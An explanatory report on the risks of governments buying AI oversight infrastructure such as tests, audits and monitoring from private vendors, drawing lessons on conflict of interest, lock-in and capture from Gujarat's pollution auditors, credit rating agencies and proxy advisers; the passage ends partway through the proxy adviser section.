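# Risks of private vendors building the infrastructure of AI oversight

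## What regulators buy from private firms, and three risks that follow

Oversight infrastructure consists of the tests, audits, technical standards, registers and monitoring software that regulators use to judge AI systems. If a law forbids companies to release a model that would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, for example, someone has to write a test of that ability, run it on the model and decide what score is too high. Governments do some of this work themselves and buy much of it from vendors, private organisations that may be commercial or nonprofit. Many vendors also take money from developers, the companies that build AI systems, or need their permission to examine those systems properly. These arrangements create three risks for the regulator: conflict of interest, lock-in and capture. Financial auditing and credit rating faced the same risks long before AI regulation did.

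### What the infrastructure consists of

A test measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026) is fitting into the European Commission's framework for assessing models. An audit checks a system or a company against stated criteria and ends in a formal finding. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual audit from 2028, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. An evaluator is an organisation that carries out tests or audits, and an auditor is an evaluator that issues formal findings.

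Technical standards set common requirements, such as those in ISO/IEC 42006 for bodies that audit and certify how companies manage AI. A register is an official list, such as the one that California's AI auditors must join by 2029. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) describes "compliance dashboards", monitoring software that gathers live data from companies and turns it into reports on compliance with laws such as the EU's AI Act.

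The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, has bought several of these things at once. The European Commission's call for tenders, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, splits the work into six lots. Their total value is €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover a type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth covers software and cloud support for testing AI agents. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the CBRN work for three years. Its main partners are SecureBio and SaferAI.

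Besides running tests, the contractors build new ones, propose thresholds, hold workshops with the AI Office to decide which scenarios are dangerous, and brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents. The Office will therefore get much of its knowledge of these dangers through its contractors.

### Why governments buy it

Few people can do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a few hundred specialists work full-time on safety testing of the most capable models, including those at government institutes and nonprofits. Public bodies that want to hire them often have salary caps.

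British procurement records show how few suppliers there can be to choose from. In October 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) awarded SaferAI £63,542.92 to review the risk assessment methods of the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. The department did not advertise the contract, citing "absence of competition for technical reasons", and received one tender. An older notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, names Trail of Bits as the only possible supplier of a piece of AI research. The AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, bought biology tests from FutureHouse on the same ground.

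Speed is another reason to buy. DSIT (2025) bought outside tests to "massively increase" AISI's stock, under a contract lasting little more than five months. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that when harm is imminent and no adequate test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do so. Buying is also cheaper, at least at first. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Public vs Private Bodies* that a public auditor of advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees. The Commission's entire tender is worth about an eighth of one year of AISI's funding.

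Regulators also buy access to models. Developers largely decide who sees an unreleased model and how closely. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes members as bringing in outside assessors at the times and depths they judge most useful. The European think tank interface has therefore urged the AI Office to develop a group of assessors that developers trust with their information. An evaluator that developers already trust can give a regulator evidence that the regulator would otherwise need a legal order to obtain.

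Supporters see private supply as more than a stopgap. They say good inspection has often started outside government. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded the inspection association that grew into the first TÜV. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls for AI to follow that example before its first disaster. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from Fathom, an American group that promotes private verification of AI, takes Underwriters Laboratories as its example, whose mark on a toaster buyers accept without question. Supporters also argue that because AI changes quickly and has so many uses, evaluating a hiring tool requires different knowledge from evaluating a model that can design proteins, and a market can support both kinds of evaluator. Brundage and colleagues argue that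 private auditors spare the public a choice between developers that assess themselves and governments that must supply all the expertise, capacity and agility. Credible findings also give developers something to compete for. "Companies move very quickly, and they respond very quickly to incentives," Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce said at Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*.

Evidence from older industries supports part of this case. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies were most involved where harm to outsiders could be severe, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify, as in aircraft certification. In the authorisation of radio equipment, private auditors collect and assess the evidence, and a public body oversees their work. Based on this comparison, they would leave governance audits, security audits and tests that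 need only a model's inputs and outputs to a private market under public supervision. They want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that examine a model's internals. Their study describes who does the auditing but does not measure how well it works.

### Conflict of interest, lock-in and capture

A conflict of interest is a tie of money, ownership, career or access that gives an examiner a reason to favour one finding. Koivula and Tlaie mention evaluators who hold shares in a developer, often because they used to work there and cannot yet sell, and evaluators who may later want a job there. An examiner with such a tie can still report honestly, but the tie is a conflict either way, so rules usually require disclosure or withdrawal even without proof of bias.

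Lock-in is a regulator's inability to change supplier without losing data, comparability, skills or legal continuity. It can happen even if everyone acts honestly. Suppose the AI Office set its danger threshold at a certain score on one vendor's virology test. If it later dropped that vendor, it could not compare next year's models with this year's without rerunning the old models on the new test, and a developer ordered to restrict a model might challenge the new test in court.

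Capture occurs when oversight gradually shifts towards the interests of those overseen, or of those who sell the oversight. It is harder to spot because it can result from a long series of reasonable decisions. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models and now develops risk models and tests for enforcing the AI Act. Its experience with the code is a good reason to hire it, and its two roles are not evidence of capture. But a regulator that relies on the same few advisers for the rule, the test and the threshold has fewer people around it who might point out that it started with the wrong question.

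Kalkar and colleagues worry about this because evaluators and developers' staff share careers, friends and ideas about which risks matter. They think the current focus on catastrophic risk already puts the developers' agenda ahead of more ordinary harms. The Commission's tender is some evidence against this, since it has separate lots for manipulation and for sociotechnical risks.

Lock-in and bias can occur separately, since a regulator may be unable to replace an honest vendor, and a vendor with many competitors may still be biased. Reducing one risk can also increase the other. A regulator can avoid lock-in by keeping several suppliers in competition, but if the company being examined chooses its examiner, that competition lets it pick the most lenient one.

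### Five ways to pay an examiner

In the simplest arrangement, the developer chooses an evaluator and pays for the evaluation. This needs no new law and puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. But an evaluator that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to please the developer, and Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping" through bias that may be unconscious. The record of pollution auditors and credit rating agencies lends some support to that warning.

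The user of the finding, whether an insurer, an investor or a company that plans to build on the model, can pay for it instead. Insurers look attractive as buyers because they lose money when they misjudge risk. But findings are easy to share, so each user has a reason to wait for another to buy them, and users are more willing to pay to learn about dangers to themselves than about dangers to bystanders. Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies altogether.

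When taxpayers fund the examiner, as in the Commission's tender, the developer doesn't pay for its own examination. But public funding also exposes the examiner to budget cuts and changes of government, and the public pays to check products that others profit from.

Under a pooled fund, many companies pay compulsory fees to a third party, which assigns and pays the examiners. Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary forerunner in which each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, but the Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. This is where a pool is vulnerable, because anyone who controls its board or its next payment regains the leverage that pooling should have removed. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable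 trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, but the Board still relies on Meta for further payments. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law to compel the fees, and would keep both companies and examiners from running the fund.

That leaves philanthropy, which together with developers' payments funds most AI evaluation today. Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and insufficient. Donors can also have interests of their own. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced financial and personnel ties from members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, to the AI industry and to effective altruism charities. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), objected that the Forum's independence rules let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Such ties are conflicts of interest,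 but showing that they have softened a finding would take further evidence.

### When leniency pays

Some simple arithmetic shows why it matters who chooses the examiner, even when the fee and the payer stay the same. Suppose an auditor discovers a serious fault and thinks of leaving it out of the report. Honesty costs the auditor the added chance of losing the client, *p*, times the future fees from that client, *F*. Leniency costs it the chance of discovery, *q*, times the penalty, *P*, which includes fines, lost accreditation and the departure of other clients. Leniency pays when

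*p* × *F* > *q* × *P*.

The figures in the table are invented. The auditor charges €2 million a year and expects five more years of work, so *F* is €10 million.

| Invented figures | Developer chooses the auditor | Third party assigns the auditor | Developer chooses, but discovery is twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of losing the work (*p*) | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| Future fees (*F*) | €10m | €10m | €10m |
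| Expected cost of honesty | €3m | €0.2m | €3m |
| Chance of discovery (*q*) | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Penalty (*P*) | €40m | €40m | €40m |
| Expected cost of leniency | €2m | €2m | €4m |
| What pays | Leniency, by €1m | Honesty, by €1.8m | Honesty, by €1m |

In the second case the developer may still pay the whole fee, but *p* is lower because the auditor's next job now depends on someone whom bad news does not hurt. If the assigning body itself answers to developers, *p* rises again, and with these numbers leniency becomes profitable once *p* passes 20 per cent.

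The auditor's size affects the penalty, *P*. A firm with a hundred clients risks losing all of them with each report, whereas a small evaluator that depends on one developer for its income has much less to lose if its leniency is exposed. If the penalty in the first case above were €15 million, the expected cost of leniency would fall from €2 million to €0.75 million.

A developer can withhold access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with developers in order to see future models, and may feel pressure to avoid findings that would endanger this access. If the value of continued access replaces *F*, the same inequality applies to a nonprofit that takes no fees. A third party that assigns examiners but cannot compel access has therefore solved only part of the problem. The formula also leaves out professional pride and fear of embarrassment,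 which matter too.

### Who pays, who chooses, who owns the tool, who may publish

These four questions cover most of what matters in an arrangement. The party that pays for a review often chooses the reviewer too, but not always. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank or other regulated firm to be reviewed by an outside "skilled person". The firm always pays, but the regulator can appoint the reviewer itself, which gives it the benefit of assignment at no charge to the taxpayer.

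Ownership of the tool decides who can carry on when a contract ends. The Commission asked for new tests that are private to it, while SecureBio's virology test is one the supplier already had. Even owning all the test questions may not be enough if a regulator rents everything needed to run them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the authority to design a test from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access needed to run it. In its review of documents from twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who had that authority but did not control those resources were at most partially independent. Governments can end up in the same position. Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks and translated test data for an international exercise in 2025, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published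 record does not show Kenya running any model.

Contracts usually determine what evaluators can publish. Evaluators negotiate the terms individually with developers, and Brundage and colleagues report that these terms often limit disclosure. Some limits are sensible, since a full report may contain trade secrets or instructions for misuse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside developers, makes full editorial control for evaluators a minimum condition, but accepts that developers may ask for notice and review to protect sensitive information. It also warns that overly strict review could delay disclosure or discourage evaluators from raising concerns. An important detail in any contract is whether the developer can remove only sensitive information or also conclusions it dislikes.

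## Pollution auditors and credit raters: what happens when the examined firm pays

With the invented figures above, an auditor whose client could replace it profited from leniency. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested that prediction in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had hired and paid their own pollution auditors since 1996. They worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for a random half of the plants and keep it the same for the rest. Auditors under the changed system were about 80 per cent less likely than the others to report an illegal reading as legal, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

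### Gujarat's auditors under the old system

The Gujarat High Court created the audits because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each plant with high pollution potential had to file an audit every year. The plant picked a certified audit firm and agreed a price with it. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled waste water and boiler smoke, and sent their report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

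The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports and void its audits of other plants.

These safeguards did not make Gujarat's audits honest. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been doing all of it. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Gujarat had, on paper, versions of the revocable licence and periodic review that Kalkar and colleagues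 want for AI evaluators.

### The experiment

The study covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, with 233 in the reformed group. In 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned each of these 233 plants an auditor, which the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges that never audited such plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.

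In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

and averaged the results over water and air pollutants. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the back-checkers agreed. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same. In the terms of the earlier inequality, assignment lowered *p*, the chance that honesty would cost the auditor its client, and back-checks raised *q*, the chance of discovery.

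Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the unreformed plants, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 93 per cent of plants were within this limit, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors' readings also bunched just under the limit, where a false figure was least likely to attract attention.

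| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Bunching can also occur because plants clean up just enough to pass, or because a captured regulator sets the limit where most plants already are. In either case, the back-checks would have bunched too.

Across all eight pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal, and the reform cut this by 23 percentage points. Some cheating continued, as the 39 per cent in the table shows. Some audit firms (15 in 2010) worked in both groups at once, and they reported more pollution at the reformed plants than at the others. The researchers could therefore rule out that the reform had simply attracted more honest auditors.

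About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reformed group. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made the cuts. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the unreformed group also widen the gap, and capping their readings reduces the average effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

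### What the design can credit

The experiment shows that the package worked. Every plant under the reformed system got randomly assigned auditors, central payment, the higher flat fee and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

There is some evidence about which parts of the reform mattered. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the others, when the accuracy bonus began. That suggests the bonus mattered, but nobody randomised its timing, and something else might have changed that season. There is weaker evidence that a recent back-check by itself made auditors more accurate at plants still under the old system.

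Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If nobody checks the work, auditors can take a higher fee without doing better work. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins clients even with some checking. Assigning auditors achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A government that moved payment to a central pool and changed nothing else could not cite Gujarat as proof that this would work.

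The experiment also did not test a compulsory levy, since the researchers had raised the money in the pool themselves. It lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues concede that the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

### How ratings acquired legal force

The law required Gujarat's plants to buy audits, while credit ratings gained legal force more gradually. John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, and he and his competitors sold them to investors in manuals. In 1936, according to a Mercatus Center history, an American bank regulator used those manuals as a guide to restrict which bonds banks could buy. Later rules tied the capital that insurers must hold to the ratings of their bonds, and limited many funds to bonds rated BBB or better ("investment grade").

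White (2010), in *Markets*, describes this as regulators outsourcing their judgement. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, created an official category for agencies whose ratings counted under such rules. The category became a barrier to new competitors, as White told a Senate committee. At the end of 2000 it had only three members: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

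Rules like these give an agency a regulatory licence, meaning that its ratings have legal force and are in demand whatever their quality. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, point out that modern ratings could have large effects even if they conveyed no information about risk, because they determine what many investors are allowed to hold. An investor who distrusts an agency may still need its rating. Proxy advisers, which advise shareholders on how to vote, later benefited from similar demand.

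Credit rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging the companies that sell the bonds in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying was making ratings easy to share. By 2008, S&P was charging companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or up to $212,500 on a $500 million bond.

An issuer that controls which ratings appear can approach several agencies and pay for the most favorable rating. This practice, called rating shopping, is limited in ordinary corporate bonds because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all of those in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. It is easier with structured products, which bundle mortgages or other loans and sell slices with different levels of risk. Little information about the loans is public, so an issuer can prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the data.

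Before 2008, a bank that was denied the top rating, AAA, by one agency for a bundle of loans could take the same bundle to another. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that the market "actually penalizes quality", because issuers gave the work to whichever agency demanded the smallest safety cushion for its highest rating. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky subprime mortgages, and when the housing market collapsed, both the ratings and the value of the securities fell. White argues that regulation had made mistakes by three rating agencies dangerous to the whole financial system.

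### Did the switch to issuer-pays raise ratings?

The crisis alone does not show how much of the error came from the payment model, since many people who were not paid by issuers also misjudged the housing market. The switch to charging issuers in the 1970s allows a cleaner comparison, because Moody's made it in 1970 and S&P, the other main agency, in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

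While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this rise, because it was measured against Moody's ratings. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

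A higher rating can be just as accurate, however. Issuers that pay an agency also show it private information, and S&P might have learned that some bonds were safer than they looked. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) examined the same switch and found that agencies' default predictions became relatively more accurate and timely after they began charging issuers. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits.

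Bonsall's result is a serious problem for the view that the rise in ratings was pure inflation. The pattern in Jiang and colleagues' data fits a conflict of interest, but it might also fit better information, if the issuers with the most at stake disclosed the most. The 1970s evidence establishes that ratings moved in the payer's favour, but not how much of that movement was undeserved.

### Competition and reputation

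Politicians and regulators long hoped that more competitors would improve credit ratings. Fitch's growth let researchers test this. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences from 1995 to 2006 to study how Moody's and S&P ratings changed where Fitch became a stronger rival.

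A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's market share was associated with a one-step upgrade for between one in nine and one in five firms, depending on the statistical controls. The effect was larger for firms with more debt, which have more reason to care about their rating. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting default. In one calculation, where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms rated investment grade, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

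Becker and Milbourn think reputation explains this. A strict agency loses some business today but earns it back later because investors trust its name. If a new competitor will take part of those later profits, the agency's good name is worth less and it has less reason to protect it. They also considered whether Fitch had expanded in booming industries, but found no link between its market share and the demand for credit. Rating shopping is also an unlikely cause, because the two older agencies rated almost every bond that Fitch did.

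Other studies have found different results. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) found that Moody's and S&P's ratings of governments were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another entrant, DBRS, did. Among insurance raters, according to a study that Becker and Milbourn cite, S&P's entry against a single incumbent improved the information in ratings. Competition therefore does not always corrupt examiners, but these studies give little reason to expect that it will reliably improve them while the examined firm chooses its examiner.

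The usual defence of issuer-pays also rests on reputation. An agency whose ratings prove worthless should lose investors' trust, and issuers would then have no reason to pay for its ratings. According to an equity analyst writing in June 2007, S&P's position was that "reputation is more important than revenues". The defence has some support. Becker and Milbourn cite research on Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002 which found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) reports that even among the mortgage securities of 2008, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years, and concludes that issuer-pays gives a less biased signal than the alternatives.

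That shows the agencies ranked the securities roughly correctly, but not that AAA meant what investors and regulators took it to mean. If an agency moves every security up two grades, the ranking stays the same, but a rule that lets a pension fund buy anything above a certain grade now lets in riskier assets. Inaccurate ratings are also slow to damage an agency's reputation, because a bond may not default until years after its first rating. The regulatory licence weakens this check further by keeping up demand for ratings that investors have stopped trusting.

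Charging investors would not remove the problem either. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors wanted generous ratings because they could then earn the extra income without holding the extra capital required for risky bonds.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

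The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform after the crisis, required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, much as White had recommended to the Senate the year before. It also gave the SEC more power over the rating agencies and restricted the other services they could sell to the firms they rate. White (2014), in *Regulating the Credit Rating Agencies?*, notes that the SEC had already begun to expand its supervision on its own initiative.

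Issuers still pay the agencies that rate them. The Senate voted for a board that would have assigned agencies to structured products, ending the issuer's choice of its first rater, but the final Dodd-Frank Act instead asked the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to a smaller change, which was to charge upfront. An issuer that has already paid for an unwelcome opinion saves less by going elsewhere, although it can still do so. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

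### What carries over to AI testing

An AI evaluator that the developer chooses and pays has much the same reason to be lenient as a Gujarat auditor had. AI auditors could also gain a regulatory licence, as credit raters did. Once a law like Illinois's requires an annual audit, developers will need one even if nobody trusts it, and the cheapest acceptable audit may sell best. Any pooled fund for AI audits would therefore need to check the auditors' work as well as pay for it.

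AI evaluations can be harder to check than pollution audits, which weakens the comparison between them. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same instrument ten days later. Some AI tests are nearly as easy to repeat. If a developer keeps a copy of the model, another evaluator can run the same multiple-choice biology questions with the same settings and compare the scores, often cheaply. But the model on sale may have changed since the first test. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version and use the evaluator examined, and would require a new assessment after an update.

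Whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen is harder to re-test. The answer depends on which tools the testers give the model, how long they try and how they judge partial success. Two honest teams can reach different answers, so a gap between them would not reveal cheating as it did in Gujarat. For loss of control, there may be no agreed measurement at all, and therefore no back-check reading from which to calculate a fair accuracy bonus. Defaults eventually expose a bad credit rating, but a lenient judgement about a rare catastrophe could look correct for years.

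Random assignment would also need changes. The 42 audit firms in Gujarat in the first year were all certified for the same job, but in AI, a specialist in biological weapons cannot easily take over a loss-of-control test. Because so few people are qualified, the back-checkers might be the auditors' former colleagues or future employers.

A second team can still check whether the first team ran the tests it reported, used the model version it named, and drew conclusions that its transcripts support. These checks would have caught the Gujarat auditors who never took samples. They would not catch an evaluator who chose tests the model was sure to pass and then ran them all faithfully.

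## Proxy advisers: a two-firm market created by regulation

Proxy advisers advise shareholders on how to vote at company meetings. Unlike credit raters, which charge the companies they judge, proxy advisers sell their advice to investors, who can stop paying if it is bad. This should keep the advice independent of the companies. In the United States, regulation weakened that protection by giving investors a reason to buy advice whether or not they thought it was good. The largest adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), weakened it further when it began selling services to companies as well.

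A listed company's shareholders vote at least once a year on directors, auditors, executives' pay and proposals from other shareholders. Most vote by proxy, which means they authorise someone else to cast their vote. Much of the work of voting falls to fund managers and pension funds that hold shares in thousands of companies. Larcker and Tayan's *Seven Questions about Proxy Advisors* cites a count of about 40,000 directors at American public companies. A proxy adviser can research each director once and sell the result to all its clients. ISS also sells software that can fill in and submit a client's ballots.

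### How regulation made advice worth buying

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 required those who run company pension plans to act in the members' interest, and that duty came to cover how they voted the plans' shares. A bigger push came in 2003, when the SEC required fund managers that vote on clients' behalf to adopt written policies for voting in the clients' best interest, and required mutual funds to publish their votes. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) points out that most of these firms could not afford to research thousands of companies themselves.

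A fund manager that hopes to run a company's pension plan has a reason not to vote against that company's board. When the SEC adopted the 2003 rule, it accepted that a manager could show its vote was free of such a conflict by following an independent third party's recommendations under a policy set in advance. In 2004, SEC staff answered letters from two proxy advisers, ISS and Egan-Jones. The staff accepted that an adviser could count as independent even if it took consulting fees from the companies whose votes it advised on. They also let managers rely on a review of the adviser's conflict procedures instead of checking for conflicts vote by vote. A single subscription could therefore give a small fund manager both voting research and a defence against a charge of bias.

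The SEC's voting requirement applies only to managers that have accepted authority to vote, though Larcker and Tayan describe it as requiring institutions to vote on every item. But a manager with that authority could more easily subscribe to ISS than renegotiate its contracts with clients.

Regulation probably enlarged this market more than it created it. ISS opened in 1985, 18 years before the SEC's rule, and at first served public pension funds and investors with a special interest in governance. Large suppliers also have an advantage because research costs much the same to produce for one client as for a thousand. Glass Lewis, ISS's only substantial rival, started in 2003. The White House's *Executive Order 14366* (2025) puts the two firms' combined market share at "more than 90 percent", and some estimates put it at 97 per cent. ISS has more than 3,000 clients and Glass Lewis about 1,300.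 SEC staff withdrew the 2004 letters in 2018, but the two firms stayed dominant.

### Investors that follow automatically

Paul Rose, a law professor at Ohio State University, identified 114 institutions whose votes matched their proxy adviser's recommendations at least 99.5 per cent of the time in 2020. Together they managed $5 trillion. Lux and colleagues say these institutions followed either ISS or Glass Lewis, while Larcker and Tayan say they followed ISS alone.

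About 95 per cent of ballot items are routine and almost everyone votes the same way on them, so high agreement with an adviser can mean little. Rose's threshold is strict enough to be informative anyway. Out of 1,000 items, roughly 50 would be contentious, and an institution in his group could have departed from its adviser on no more than five, so it must have followed the advice on at least 45 of the 50. Using older data, Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry found in 2015 that 25 per cent of institutional investors voted "indiscriminately" with ISS.

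A sample of 713 institutions voted 95.3 per cent of their shares in favour of executive pay plans that ISS supported, and 67.6 per cent in favour of those it opposed. Some of that gap must reflect agreement with ISS, because investors would have disliked some of the plans anyway. To isolate ISS's influence, Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen compared companies just above and just below a cutoff that ISS used to choose which pay plans to examine more closely. They estimated that ISS's opposition reduced support by 25 percentage points, which suggests that its influence accounts for most of the 27.7-point gap.

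Lux and colleagues find further support by comparing institutions with small private shareholders, most of whom never see ISS's advice. When ISS opposed a proposal, support was 50.7 percentage points lower among institutions but only 1.8 points lower among private shareholders. This comparison is weaker evidence than the cutoff, because private shareholders may be more willing to trust management.

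The largest fund managers are much more independent. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which cast about a quarter of the votes at the biggest American companies, employ their own staff to study contested items. According to figures from a BlackRock co-founder, ISS supported more than 70 per cent of shareholder proposals in the 2016 and 2017 seasons, while four of the largest managers supported between 14 and 33 per cent. Investors who follow the advisers automatically still matter in close votes, and in recent seasons nearly a quarter of shareholder proposals passed or failed by a margin of 10 per cent or less.

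### ISS's other customers

ISS has a consulting arm that advises companies on governance and executive pay, the same subjects on which its analysts tell investors how to vote. The SEC acknowledged in 2010 that companies might buy this advice to win a favourable recommendation.

ISS replies that a firewall separates the two businesses. The firewall keeps information about corporate clients from the research analysts and limits contact between the two sides, and analysts' pay does not depend on consulting sales. Investors can also ask ISS for a list of its corporate clients. These safeguards make it harder for a salesperson to pressure an analyst. They do less to stop an analyst from guessing which companies are clients, since ISS has said that most of its corporate clients belong to the S&P 500, an index of large companies. A firewall also cannot change the interests of ISS's owners, who profit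 from both businesses.

The consulting arm can also benefit from harsh recommendations. Axcelis, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, told the SEC in 2013 that ISS had opposed its share plan for employees shortly before the annual meeting and then offered to help model alternatives. Garmin, which makes navigation devices, complained in 2020 that ISS had given it a poor governance assessment with little explanation and led it to believe that useful guidance would require a large consulting fee. Both accounts come from companies that ISS had criticised, and even if they are accurate, ISS may have believed its criticism. But a criticised company cannot easily tell honest advice from a sales pitch, and may pay for consulting either way.

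Glass Lewis has no such consulting arm, and the questions about its independence concern its owners. Two Canadian public investors, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and Alberta Investment Management Corporation, owned it for years. Both invested in companies Glass Lewis advised on, so they could have gained from steering other shareholders' votes. The Canadian private equity firm Peloton Capital Management owns it now. ISS belongs to Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange and earns fees from companies listed there. None of these ties is evidence that an owner has changed a recommendation.

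An adviser paid only by investors could still have a reason to bias its advice. Investors value a recommendation more when the vote is close, and Andrey Malenko, Nadya Malenko and Chester Spatt conclude in a theoretical paper that advisers can gain by biasing recommendations to make close votes more common. Egan-Jones's bond ratings had a similar weakness because the users who paid for them wanted something besides accuracy.

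### What changed when Glass Lewis arrived

The best evidence that consulting affected ISS's recommendations comes from *Outsourcing Corporate Governance*, a study by the finance professor Tao Li. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, described the 2016 version and interviewed him. Li made use of the fact that Glass Lewis began covering companies at different times. When it started covering a company that ISS already covered, investors could compare the two firms' opinions, which made any favouritism by ISS easier to notice.

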